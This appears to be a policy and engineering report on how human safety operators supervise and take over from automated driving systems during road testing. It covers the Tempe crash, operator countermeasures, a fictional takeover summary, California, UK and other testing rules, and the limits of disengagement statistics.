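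Newer work partly supports the finding. After just a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most participants in *Do you trust me?* (2023) did not intervene when their car swerved or braked for a sudden hazard. This suggests that people come to trust automation quickly. But the car responded correctly, so not intervening was the right choice, and the researchers inferred trust from the participants' behaviour rather than asking about it.

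None of these participants were trained test operators, whose job is to expect errors. Still, an operator may see a stopped car and assume the ADS is about to brake, especially if it has done so hundreds of times before. A takeover point fixed in advance should help, because the operator doesn't have to guess what the ADS will do, but none of these experiments tested one.

### How good are the countermeasures?

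In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published advice on selecting, training and overseeing operators. The table compares this advice with the evidence behind it.

| Measure | The Consortium's advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' driving experience, a clean recent record, interviews about attitude | Judgement |
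| Training with injected faults | On a closed course or in a simulator, with refreshers | Practice speeds up reactions; its effect on long-term watching is judgement |
| Two-person crews | At least two people during early testing | Judgement, and lessons from the Tempe crash |
| Breaks | 15 minutes after every 2 hours of ADS operation | Experiments show that attention declines; the interval is judgement |
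| Phone bans | No personal devices for the operator | Experiments show that phones slow takeovers; Uber's ban was not enough |
| Cameras with live alerts | Monitor alertness, eyes, head and hands | Track tests show that reminders keep eyes on the road, but not that people then act |

#### Selection

The Consortium wants a driving test, a drug test, a criminal background check, and interviews to find people with a "safety mindset". Candidates should be interested in new technology but not naively confident that it works. Screening out naive confidence makes sense, because only drivers with high trust crashed in the Swedish experiments. But those drivers rated their trust after half an hour with one car. An interview before hiring may not predict how much someone will trust an ADS after six months.

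Driving records are easier to check but are even less useful for predicting how well someone will monitor the car. The Tempe operator had no reportable crashes in the previous ten years, and the NTSB ruled out her licensing and driving experience as factors. A filmed trial shift, in which the candidate supervises a car on a closed course for two hours, would test monitoring more directly. But candidates are likely to behave better when they know someone is assessing them.

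#### Training with injected faults

The Consortium recommends that trainees first learn how the ADS normally behaves, in scenarios with known outcomes. Instructors then introduce faults and situations that the ADS cannot handle, so the trainee has to intervene. Trainees must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise on public roads. Instructors should never inject faults on public roads.

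Classroom training alone seems to do little to prevent crashes like those in the Swedish experiments. In three of the groups that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, all 45 participants had received detailed classroom training on the system's limits, and 12 still crashed. They knew in theory that the car might not react to an object in the lane, but had never seen it fail.

Injected faults could correct this, because the trainee sees the ADS fail while a person is relying on it. Simulator studies also provide good evidence that people take over faster the second time than the first, but it is uncertain whether trainees retain the lesson after a hundred uneventful hours on the road. The Consortium recommends refresher courses and frequent, random tests of operators' responses, but gives no figures for how often they are necessary.

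A company could find out how long operators can go between track sessions by bringing one group back after a month and another after three, then injecting a fault without warning during a routine drive. If the three-month group does much worse, three months is too long. The test works only if the operators believe they are there for something else.

#### Two-person crews

A second person can watch the display, log events and point out hazards, so the operator can keep looking at the road. On the icy Iowa drive, the crew discovered this way that the lidar was missing oncoming vehicles. Operators are also less likely to watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them, so the second person's presence may matter as much as their work.

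A second person helps less, however, than they would if the two made mistakes independently. If each independently missed one hazard in 10, both would miss only one in 100. In practice, they have the same experience of the ADS and may both assume that it has seen a pedestrian. If the second person is typing on a laptop, as Uber's second operators were, they may not be watching the road at all.

They can also distract the operator. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (2023) describes groups who rode in a Tesla with its driver assistance on. One driver thought the system was still on after switching it off, and the researchers believe the passengers' presence contributed to such confusion. These passengers had no task, whereas the Consortium wants each crew member to have defined duties and to talk only about operating the vehicle safely.

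The Consortium recommends two-person crews only for early testing, presumably because the ADS makes more errors then. Complacency is a reason to keep the second person longer, because by the time the ADS seems good enough for one operator, that operator is more likely to have stopped watching closely. A company that removes the second person should at least compare the operators' gaze before and after the change.

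#### Breaks

Companies should adjust the baseline of 15 minutes every 2 hours for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the ADS and how well the operator has rested. The Consortium admits there is no definitive research on shift limits for test operators, and points instead to limits for pilots, air traffic controllers, lorry and bus drivers, and train crews. Those limits range from 8 to 12 hours, but most people in these jobs are actively doing something for much of that time.

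Before the crash, Uber required a break after at most 4.5 hours of driving. It later reduced this limit to 2 hours and allowed no more than 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift.

More frequent breaks should reduce fatigue, and operators seem to find the work tiring. *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* cites a study in which supervisors of automated shuttles experienced tension, especially when the system failed to detect obstacles. But breaks every 2 hours can't prevent lapses that occur much sooner. The Tempe operator had been on the road for 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. In the Swedish experiments, half an hour was enough for lapses to occur.

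Swapping seats every 30 minutes might work better if both crew members are qualified to supervise the ADS. It would change each person's task without taking the car off the road for long. A company would need a short version of the pre-trip checks for these swaps.

#### Phone bans

Holding a device adds more than a second to the average takeover time, which is a strong reason to ban devices, but a ban is hard to enforce. Uber banned phones, taught the rule in the first week of training and, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), displayed a poster in its garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait".

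Locking phones in the boot or in a box before the trip would be more reliable than asking people to ignore them. The crew still needs a way to call for help, which the second member can look after. The Consortium bans personal devices for both crew members while the ADS is driving. A company should apply the same rule to its own messages, which are harder for an employee to ignore.

A ban also does not prevent daydreaming. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people's minds wander during monotonous driving tasks, whether they intend it or not.

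#### Cameras with live alerts

A camera can check all day whether the operator is looking at the road, which no supervisor has time to do. At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The Consortium recommends some form of monitoring and recording for every operator. If the system doesn't give live alerts, the company should review the recordings periodically.

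The length of the permitted glance greatly affects how much time the operator has to react and brake. In Tempe, the operator's last look down began 6 seconds before impact. A chime after 3 seconds would have sounded when the car was about 58 m from Herzberg. Full braking needed 22 m, so the operator would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake. A chime after 4 seconds would have left only 0.8 seconds, about the average reaction time of a trained operator who was already watching.

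Operators have to check mirrors and displays, and if the limit is so short that the chime sounds at every check, they will learn to ignore it. Eye trackers also make mistakes. In *Adaptive automation* (2018), the tracker sometimes failed to detect the driver's eyes, more often with some drivers than with others. The Consortium therefore advises companies to use mature monitoring technology and not to test it on public roads alongside the ADS.

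Alerts might have been more useful earlier in the trip. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down seven times for at least 3 seconds each, so she would have heard a chime several times before she reached Herzberg. If a supervisor had received the reports immediately, someone could have called the car in. A company can also limit the total time that an operator looks away, such as to 10 seconds in any minute, to catch operators who look away often but briefly.

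Victor and colleagues found that reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But a camera can't easily tell whether an operator who is looking at a pedestrian expects to have to brake.

The recordings may still contain useful warning signs. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, an earlier analysis of the same drivers linked crashing with three patterns during the uneventful half hour: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A supervisor could use these patterns to decide which operators to send back to the track, but they are too crude to justify dismissing anyone.

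### Can anyone be good at this?

The most serious objection to supervised testing is that no selection or training can make people good at watching for rare failures. The NTSB concludes from the research that humans are "very poor at this task". If so, better training may teach operators exactly what to do without enabling them to keep doing it for a whole shift.

The Consortium recommends teaching operators to expect failure, adjusting breaks to the maturity of the ADS, and relying more on monitoring as failures become rarer. The advice is sensible, but the Consortium offers no evidence that operators who follow it miss fewer hazards.

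A better reply is that failures aren't rare in many prototypes. The Iowa operators chose to take over about once every 5 miles during the winter drives. People who intervene this often are still actively involved in the driving, so the research on rare events has limited relevance to them. The objection becomes much stronger once an ADS can run for days without help, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut the crew to one.

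Testers can also point to safety records that make their operators seem to be doing their job well. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The test vehicle hit something in only two.

But such a record measures the ADS and the operator together. An operator who never looks up will have a perfect record for as long as the ADS makes no dangerous error. Suppose an operator looks away a third of the time, as the one in Tempe did, and the ADS makes one dangerous error every 100,000 miles. If the errors are equally likely at any moment, the operator will drive an average of 300,000 miles, or 15 years at 20,000 miles a year, before an error happens while they are looking away.

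To know whether its operators are watching, a company therefore has to measure it directly, by recording their gaze and staging unannounced faults on a closed track. It should also assume that some operators will miss something. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

A prototype still needs its operator, but an independent braking system can make up for some of the operator's lapses. Volvo's system would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it much less severe, even with nobody watching the road. Such a system helps less when an ADS drifts out of its lane or turns into oncoming traffic, so the operator still has to notice those errors.

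## How must a tester describe and prove its takeover methods?

A company that plans to test on public roads should be able to explain in a few pages how its operators take over and how it knows their methods work. This summary can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk.

A regulator's reviewer reads the summary before deciding on a permit. Operators should read it too, because if it differs from their training, one of the two is wrong. After a crash, investigators can compare the summary with what the vehicle did.

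These readers all need to know what the operator does, what switches off and what stays on, when the operator must act, which test supports the claim, and who is responsible for it. A sentence such as "The operator can override the system at any time" is of little use to a reviewer because it leaves out how hard the operator has to push the wheel and whether pressing the brake also ends automatic steering.

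### A model summary

The van in this example, its crew rules and all the figures are fictional.

#### Heron test van: how the operator takes over

The Heron is an electric delivery van with a prototype Level 4 ADS, software version 4.2. It drives itself at up to 40 mph on mapped suburban streets. An operator supervises it from the driver's seat, while a co-driver watches the display and keeps the log. The steering has a mechanical link to the front wheels and the brakes are hydraulic, so both still work without electrical power.

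The first four methods in the table switch off the whole ADS, including automatic steering. A tone sounds and the dashboard shows "MANUAL". The ADS stays off until the operator presses the engage button. The van's factory emergency braking is on in both modes.

| Method | Effect | Test on a dry track | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the brake | ADS off within 0.1 s; the van brakes as hard as the operator presses | 300 presses at 10–40 mph, no failures | Brake engineer |
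| Turn the wheel with more than 2.5 N m | ADS off within 0.3 s; the motor's resistance fades out | 300 turns, 100 of them in bends, no failures | Steering engineer |
| Press the accelerator | ADS off within 0.1 s; the van speeds up | 300 presses, no failures | Drive engineer |
| Press the button on the steering wheel | ADS off within 0.1 s; the van coasts | 300 presses, no failures | Controls engineer |
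| Press the red emergency button | Cuts power to the steering motor and brakes to a stop; the operator has to steer | 60 stops from 40 mph, no failures | Brake engineer |
| Respond to a takeover request | The ADS drives on for 8 s, then stops in its lane if nobody takes over | 100 injected sensor faults, no request in 3 of them | Perception engineer |

The operator must take over:

- when the van leaves its mapped route, or reaches roadworks or a person directing traffic
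- in snow or ice, when the wipers need their fastest setting, or when visibility falls below 150 m
- if the van is travelling at 40 mph and has not begun to brake 80 m from a stopped vehicle
- after any alert, or if the van moves in a way the operator can't explain
- if either crew member feels tired, unwell or unsure

Operators must not wait for a takeover request, because the ADS failed to issue one in 3 of the 100 fault tests. All 12 operators have recovered from an unannounced steering fault on the track. The head of operations is responsible for these rules and for training. The head of safety signs this summary and decides which tests to repeat after each change to the software or hardware.

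### What should a reviewer question?

"No failures" means little without the number of attempts. If an override fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

This upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% for 300 presses and about 5% for 60 emergency stops. All 12 operators recovered from a steering fault, but operators like them could still fail 22% of the time. To show that an override fails less than once in 10,000 presses, the company would need about 30,000 presses without a failure. That many presses would have to be done by a machine on a bench rather than a driver on a track. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the Heron was tested only on a dry track.

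The methods on a long list can also share a weakness that the list doesn't show. If the brake, wheel, accelerator and button all send their signals to the same computer, a crash of that computer could disable all four. The emergency button is a backup only if it cuts the power without going through that computer. The reviewer should ask which parts the methods share and request a test with each shared part switched off.

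The stopping formula provides a check on the 80 m rule. At 40 mph on a wet road, an operator whose brakes start to work after 1.5 seconds needs 67 m, which leaves 13 m to spare. If the delay is 2.4 seconds, the earlier estimate for a slow trained operator, the van needs 83 m, which is 3 m more than the rule allows. An operator who is watching for a fixed point should be quicker than that, but the company could easily increase the distance to 90 m or lower the van's speed in rain.

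The three missing takeover requests need an explanation. If they had different causes, the ADS may be a little unreliable at detecting faults. If all three involved the same sensor, the ADS may never detect that sensor's failures, and the operators need to know which sensor it is.

The biggest gap in the Heron summary is the lack of evidence on whether operators watch the road. The company should add how often operators look away, how many recordings supervisors have reviewed, and what happened after a violation. In early 2018 Uber could truthfully have written that it trained its operators, banned phones and filmed them at the wheel. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, but a reviewer would have had to ask for the inspection records to find that out.

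### What does California require?

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the full text.

A company that tests with an operator needs a two-year permit. The operator must sit in the driver's seat and be able to take over immediately.

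The definition of a test driver requires the ability to take over in every case, though another clause in the rules is looser. That clause requires an operator to have situational awareness "or" to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over. Read alone, it would seem to allow an operator who understands the situation but isn't ready to act, which the definition rules out.

The company certifies that each operator is competent and meets conditions on their driving record. Among other things, operators must have held a licence for three years and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must also file an outline and description of its training programme, and send the department any material changes within 10 business days.

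Before its vehicles go on public roads, the company must test them under controlled conditions that simulate each intended operational design domain (ODD) "as closely as practicable". It must also have "reasonably determined" that they are safe to operate in each ODD. The rules don't specify a number of tests or a pass mark.

The application must also include a comprehensive description of the safety case. It must cover malfunctions, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, cybersecurity, daily operations and the risks of artificial intelligence. The rules list 14 core elements, 10 of which apply to testing with an operator.

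A summary like the Heron's would fit under several of the ten elements, though none is specifically about takeover methods. One concerns interactions between people and the vehicle that affect safety. Another concerns changes to the original vehicle and their effect on its safety features. A company that had switched off the factory's emergency braking, as Uber did, would disclose it there. The element on testing covers how the company deals with failed tests. The list isn't exhaustive, so a company can also give takeovers a section of their own.

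The rules for operators of light vehicles do not require attention cameras, regular breaks or a second crew member. Truck operators must follow the limits on working hours for commercial drivers. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue.

The department checks within 10 business days whether an application is complete and then reviews its substance, sometimes with outside experts. After granting a permit, it can restrict where, when and in what weather a company tests. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately.

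### Who has to state the weather limits?

For driverless testing and deployment only, the safety case must address the ODD, and the company must identify the weather and other conditions in which the ADS can't operate reliably and explain how the ADS disengages safely outside its ODD. A company that tests with an operator does not have to state these limits in its application.

The operator has to make up for this. California requires operators to know the limitations of the ADS and to be capable of driving safely in all conditions that the company tests in or that the vehicle can reasonably be expected to encounter. A company can't send out someone who has never driven on snow if snow is likely on the route.

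This makes some sense, because early tests are partly meant to find the limits. But being able to drive in snow is different from knowing when the ADS no longer can, as the icy Iowa drive showed.

Operators may also face the worst conditions before the company has to declare any limits. Before driverless testing, a truck developer needs 500,000 supervised miles that cover all the conditions in which it wants to run driverless. If it wants its trucks to run driverless in heavy rain, operators have to supervise them in heavy rain first.

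A tester should therefore include provisional weather limits in its takeover summary even where no rule requires them. The tester can relax these limits as it gathers evidence, and the reviewer can see the basis for each change.

### What do other places require?

In the United Kingdom, a company does not need a permit to test an automated vehicle with an operator, according to the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. It must have insurance, a roadworthy vehicle, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take over. The rest of the code is mostly guidance, but ignoring it may count against a company in court.

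The 2023 code's guidance on takeovers is more specific than California's rules. Operators should be able to retake control quickly and easily, and should always have a clear indication of whether they or the system is driving. The company should prove the handover on a private track first. It should also monitor operators for distraction, and if one doesn't respond to a takeover request, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition as far as reasonably possible.

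The Department for Transport also expects a detailed safety case and recommends publishing a shorter version, but nobody has to approve either one before the trial. According to its *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the department updated the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, so testers need to check these details against the latest text.

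British testers can also use BSI's specification *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, published in March 2026. It covers safety cases for trials with an operator in the vehicle, including evidence that the overrides are dependable enough to count as a safety measure, both in emergencies and when the operator takes over early. ISHN's *BSI makes PAS 1881:2026 update draft available for public consultation* lists the design of override controls among the main changes from the previous edition.

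According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), passenger services without a safety driver come under a separate British permit scheme, whose rules date from 15 May 2026.

The table compares these rules with those of four other places. The German and Chinese entries describe national rules from 2021, and the Japanese entry describes national rules from 2016. Those countries may have amended their rules since.

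| Place | Permission to test with an operator | What the operator or vehicle must be able to do | Outside check before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State permit | Operator can take over immediately from the driver's seat | State reviews a description of the safety case |
| United Kingdom | None | Operator can override the ADS at any time | None |
| Germany | Permit from the federal vehicle authority | A reliable person supervises the vehicle constantly | Authority reviews the application |
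| Japan | None if a driver sits at ordinary controls | Driver watches constantly and acts in an emergency | None |
| China | Local authorities confirm the company's safety declaration | Vehicle can switch to manual driving at any moment | Third-party laboratory tests the automated functions |
| Arizona | No sign of the application process that the NTSB recommended in 2019 | Operator obeys ordinary traffic law | No sign of the expert review that the NTSB recommended |

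The United States has no federal requirements for managing the risks of ADS tests on public roads, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. Some states have written their own, but many have not. A company that finds California's paperwork too slow can therefore test the same prototype in a state that requires much less.

The UN's new Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of finished vehicles, so it does not fill this gap. Like California's rules, it relies on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). United Nations (2026) sets out how countries in the underlying treaty can opt out of applying the regulation.

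The regulation could still influence how companies test. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They also need an audited safety management system, the processes a company uses to find and reduce risks (summarised by UN News). If a company starts keeping good records only when it applies for approval, its early road tests may be of little use as evidence.

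### What has happened to the voluntary guidance?

The main industry guidance on testing with an operator is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*. The current edition, from December 2020, incorporated the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice on selecting, training and overseeing operators. SAE International also upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice.

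J3018 is more useful for planning a test programme than for proving that the takeover works. It doesn't cover closed-course tests, simulation other than for training, or the collection and storage of data on how the vehicle and operator perform. A company can claim to follow it without showing how quickly its steering motor releases.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made six recommendations on testing. The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. The table gives the wording of each recommendation from NTSB (2019) and its status from the board's April 2026 list and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

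| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require testers to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how testers monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risks and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
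| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The two recommendations that have closed were for an association to pass on advice and for a company to improve its own management. The four that would have required a public authority to examine testers' plans were still open more than six years later.

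### Should testers certify themselves?

Critics object that testers largely certify themselves, and California's rules give them good reason to. The company decides whether its operators are competent, what its training contains and whether its track tests were sufficient. It also describes its evidence instead of submitting all of it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this on the grounds that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. But a reviewer who reads only a description can't check whether the tests went as described, only whether the argument makes sense.

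NHTSA invites companies to publish voluntary self-assessments but does not evaluate them, and the NTSB finds that many lack meaningful safety or technical information. *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes NTSB investigator Ensar Becic as saying that some had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures".

The best argument for flexible rules is that there is no agreed test of whether an ADS is safe enough. NHTSA (2020) declined to make self-assessments compulsory because it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information, and because it considered voluntary disclosure the quickest route to transparency and safety. In 2026, the California DMV likewise found no single overarching safety standard for an ADS, so it lets companies choose their standards and methods as long as they explain them.

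Designs also differ too much for one detailed rulebook. A steering override test would make no sense for a shuttle without a steering wheel. And prototypes change constantly, so requiring official approval for every software update might delay a fix for a dangerous fault.

California can still refuse a company's application, demand information after an incident and suspend a permit. A company representative must also sign, under penalty of perjury, the documents that identify its test vehicles and their software versions. But most of these powers are more useful after something has gone wrong. The state could discover beforehand that supervisors weren't checking on operators only if it knew which question to ask.

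The lack of an agreed standard is a poor reason to leave takeover methods to the company, though it is a good reason not to set a pass mark for a whole ADS. An examiner can measure how hard someone has to push the wheel, how long the motor takes to release and whether the alert sounds without judging how safe the ADS is. Regulators already limit the force a driver needs to override automatic emergency steering in production cars.

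A regulator could send an examiner to watch a short track test before the first road trip. The company would state what each control does, and the examiner would check those claims, including when one important part is disabled. This would work for a shuttle with only an emergency button and for a car with five ways to disengage. After software updates, the company could repeat the test itself and keep the results for spot checks, so that urgent fixes would not have to wait for an examiner.

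Operators' attention is harder to examine, because they will be attentive while an official is watching. The regulator could instead require figures from ordinary shifts, such as how much of the time operators look away from the road and what share of the recordings supervisors review. The company would have to review its own footage to produce these figures, though it could still falsify them afterward.

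Such checks would cost small research teams relatively more than large companies, so the requirements should depend on the risk. The Department for Transport already makes a similar distinction. Its minimum requirement for a vehicle limited to 15 mph away from public roads is only that someone can apply an emergency stop.

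## What do records of takeovers show?

Only records of ordinary driving can show how often operators take over in traffic and what happens when they do, though a short track test can show an examiner how a vehicle yields control to its operator. From 2014, California required companies to report these takeovers every year and published the results. In 2026 it replaced those reports with a different kind.

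### What did California count as a disengagement?

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the former rule defined a disengagement as switching off automated driving either because the technology failed or because safe operation required the operator to take manual control immediately.

The second reason leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Suppose an operator brakes for a car cutting in, and engineers later find that the ADS was about to brake too. One company might decide that safety required the takeover and report it, while another might not. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" and notes that teams report different things.

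Even the regulator, California DMV, has described the rule more broadly than it is worded, saying that it covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. By that description, a company would have to report an operator who switched off the ADS to go to lunch, although the rule's wording does not require it. California DMV also warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

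Operators probably start most takeovers, as they did in Iowa. California's reports described where and under what conditions disengagements happened, but most public discussion reduced them to the miles driven per disengagement.

### The last annual figures

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The Assembly counts 4.19 million of the more than 9 million test miles as driverless, which leaves about 5 million with an operator. In the previous year, operators supervised 3.9 million of 4.5 million miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Supervised testing was therefore still growing, but much more slowly than driverless testing.

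Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three companies.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, uses these figures to argue that Nuro is not ready. California gave Nuro a driverless testing permit three months after releasing the figures, so it evidently did not consider them decisive.

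Zoox's figure rests on only 20 events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one event per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per event in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which is too large a drop to be chance. But we can't tell from the figure whether the software got worse, the streets were harder to drive, or the operators became more cautious.

Waymo's older figures are harder still to interpret. According to Robohub, the company's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 between two annual reports. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives a figure of 29,945 for 2020. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that Waymo's system was better in 2020 than in 2025, when the company was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California.

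A more likely explanation is that Waymo's test miles changed. Companies did not have to report disengagements that occurred while driving under a deployment permit, which lets them run a public service. Once an ADS handles an area well, the company can move its driving there out of the test programme. The remaining test miles are then more likely to involve new places or unfinished software, so the published figure can get worse even as the company's system improves.

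### How caution lowers the score

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. Company A tests on crowded city streets with operators who take over early. Company B tests on quiet suburban roads with operators who often look away.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ADS errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that operators catch | 20 | 5 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 180 | 5 |
| All takeovers | 200 | 10 |
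| Miles per takeover | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 0 | 5 |

Company B looks 20 times better, but only its vehicles make dangerous errors without anyone stepping in. Its ADS may not be better either, because an ADS has many more chances to go wrong on city streets.

If M is the number of miles, E the number of dangerous errors, c the share that operators catch and P the number of precautionary takeovers, the score is

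M / (cE + P)

A company can raise this score by reducing E, which is what the public wants. It can also do so by discouraging precautionary takeovers, driving on easier roads, or employing operators who miss more errors. Operators who know that their employer will publish the score have a reason to wait a little longer before taking over.

Comparing a company's current records with its earlier ones avoids some of these problems, but only if its roads, operators and instructions stay the same, which they seldom do for long in a test programme.

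### What would have happened without the takeover?

Engineers can try to separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones by replaying them in a counterfactual simulation, in which the operator never steps in. They load the recorded scene from a few seconds before the takeover and run the software version that was in the vehicle. They check that the simulated vehicle does what the real one did until the takeover. From then on, they ignore the operator's inputs and let the software continue. The result might be a crash at a certain speed, a near miss or neither.

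Engineers simulate what would have happened if the operator hadn't braked. The main difficulty is that other people reacted to what the operator did, so the engineers have to assume what those people would have done otherwise.

This assumption can determine the result. Suppose a test vehicle is travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) when a car moves in 20 m ahead at 24 m/s, and the operator brakes at once. In the simulation, the ADS starts to brake two seconds later, at 6 m/s². If the other car keeps a steady speed, the gap never falls below about 8 m, and the takeover looks unnecessary. But if the other driver is braking at 2 m/s² throughout, the gap is only 6 m when the ADS starts to brake, and the vehicle hits the car at a relative speed of about 13 mph.

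Engineers can reduce this problem by running many variations and reporting the share that end in a collision, rather than a single result. After the Tempe crash, Volvo ran 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's movements.

Simulations depend on other assumptions too. When the simulated vehicle leaves the path that the real one took, its cameras and lidar would see the scene from a different position, so engineers have to generate that data. They also have to know how much grip the road had. Some faults depend on the timing of messages between computers, so they may not recur in the replay.

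A replay that ends in a crash gives engineers a strong reason to look for a fault in the software. One that ends harmlessly is weaker evidence that the operator could have waited, because it covers only the futures the engineers chose to simulate. Companies should be careful about showing operators such results, because an operator who hears every week that most of their takeovers were unnecessary will probably start to take over later.

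Companies also run these simulations with their own software and assumptions. If they could use the results to decide what to report, takeovers would go unreported whenever a simulation overrated the vehicle. The California DMV now requires companies to report system failures regardless of simulation results.

### What companies must report now

The new duties began 120 days after the 2026 rules took effect, so the new records go back only a few months. The table lists the duties that apply to testing with an operator.

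| Report | What triggers it | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | The operator takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably | Time, place and cause, every month |
| Braking event | The ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Time, place, vehicle, what the ADS detected, its distance and closing speed, speed lost and hardest braking, every month |
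| Crash | Federal rules require a crash report | The full federal report, by the federal deadline |
| Mileage | The vehicle drives in autonomous mode on public roads | Miles for each vehicle, every month |

A system failure can be in the ADS or another part of the vehicle, and it includes cases where the ADS keeps driving but performs worse. The company must describe the cause in plain language, using categories such as software, hardware, weather, roadworks and the actions of other road users. The required details do not include the operator's reaction time, the vehicle's speed or the control the operator used. The department can ask for more, including sensor data and commands from the 30 seconds before the event.

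Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, so the ADS has to brake slightly harder or longer to reach the 3 m/s reduction in the braking threshold. At 6 m/s², half a second is just enough. If the ADS brakes hard for something that isn't there, the company has to report that the ADS recognised no object, which should make phantom braking easier to find.

The 5 m/s² threshold suits dry roads. On a wet road or packed snow, an ADS that brakes as hard as it can may never reach it, so those emergency stops would not count.

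### What disappears from view?

California's 2024 draft regulations proposed monthly disengagement reports. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), supported the proposal, but the industry opposed it. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters wanted to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. The department agreed and concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

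This conclusion is right about miles per disengagement. Companies also have one less reason to discourage precautionary takeovers if these aren't counted, which is probably the greatest benefit of the change. Monthly reports with locations should help the department notice a problem sooner than an annual total would.

But the new count still makes a company look better when its operators miss errors. If every dangerous error in the invented example counts as a system failure, Company A now reports 20 takeovers and Company B reports 5. Company B still looks four times better because the errors its operators miss do not lead to takeovers.

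The definition of a system failure is another problem. The ADS may be slow to respond when a car cuts in, even though every sensor and computer is working. If the operator takes over, the company has to decide whether the slow response was a malfunction. The categories for software and other road users suggest that it could be, but SFMTA (2025) objected that the term appears "to be entirely subjective". If the company decides nothing malfunctioned, it doesn't report the takeover. It doesn't report a braking event either, because the operator did the braking. The takeovers that matter most for judging an operator may therefore appear in neither record.

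SFMTA also objected that hardly any San Francisco streets apart from freeways have speed limits of 35 mph or higher. Most hard braking in the city would therefore go unreported, even though much of California's automated driving takes place there. A lower threshold would add reports of harmless braking, but pedestrians can die when cars hit them at well below 35 mph. SFMTA suggested the sensible compromise of reporting any hard braking that involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The department kept the 35 mph threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because reports of harmless braking might mislead the public.

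The agency had also asked for mileage by county and large city. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how many failures happen per mile on city streets. They may not see all the failures either, because the reporting rules require companies to send their data to the department without requiring the department to publish it, and companies can ask to keep parts confidential.

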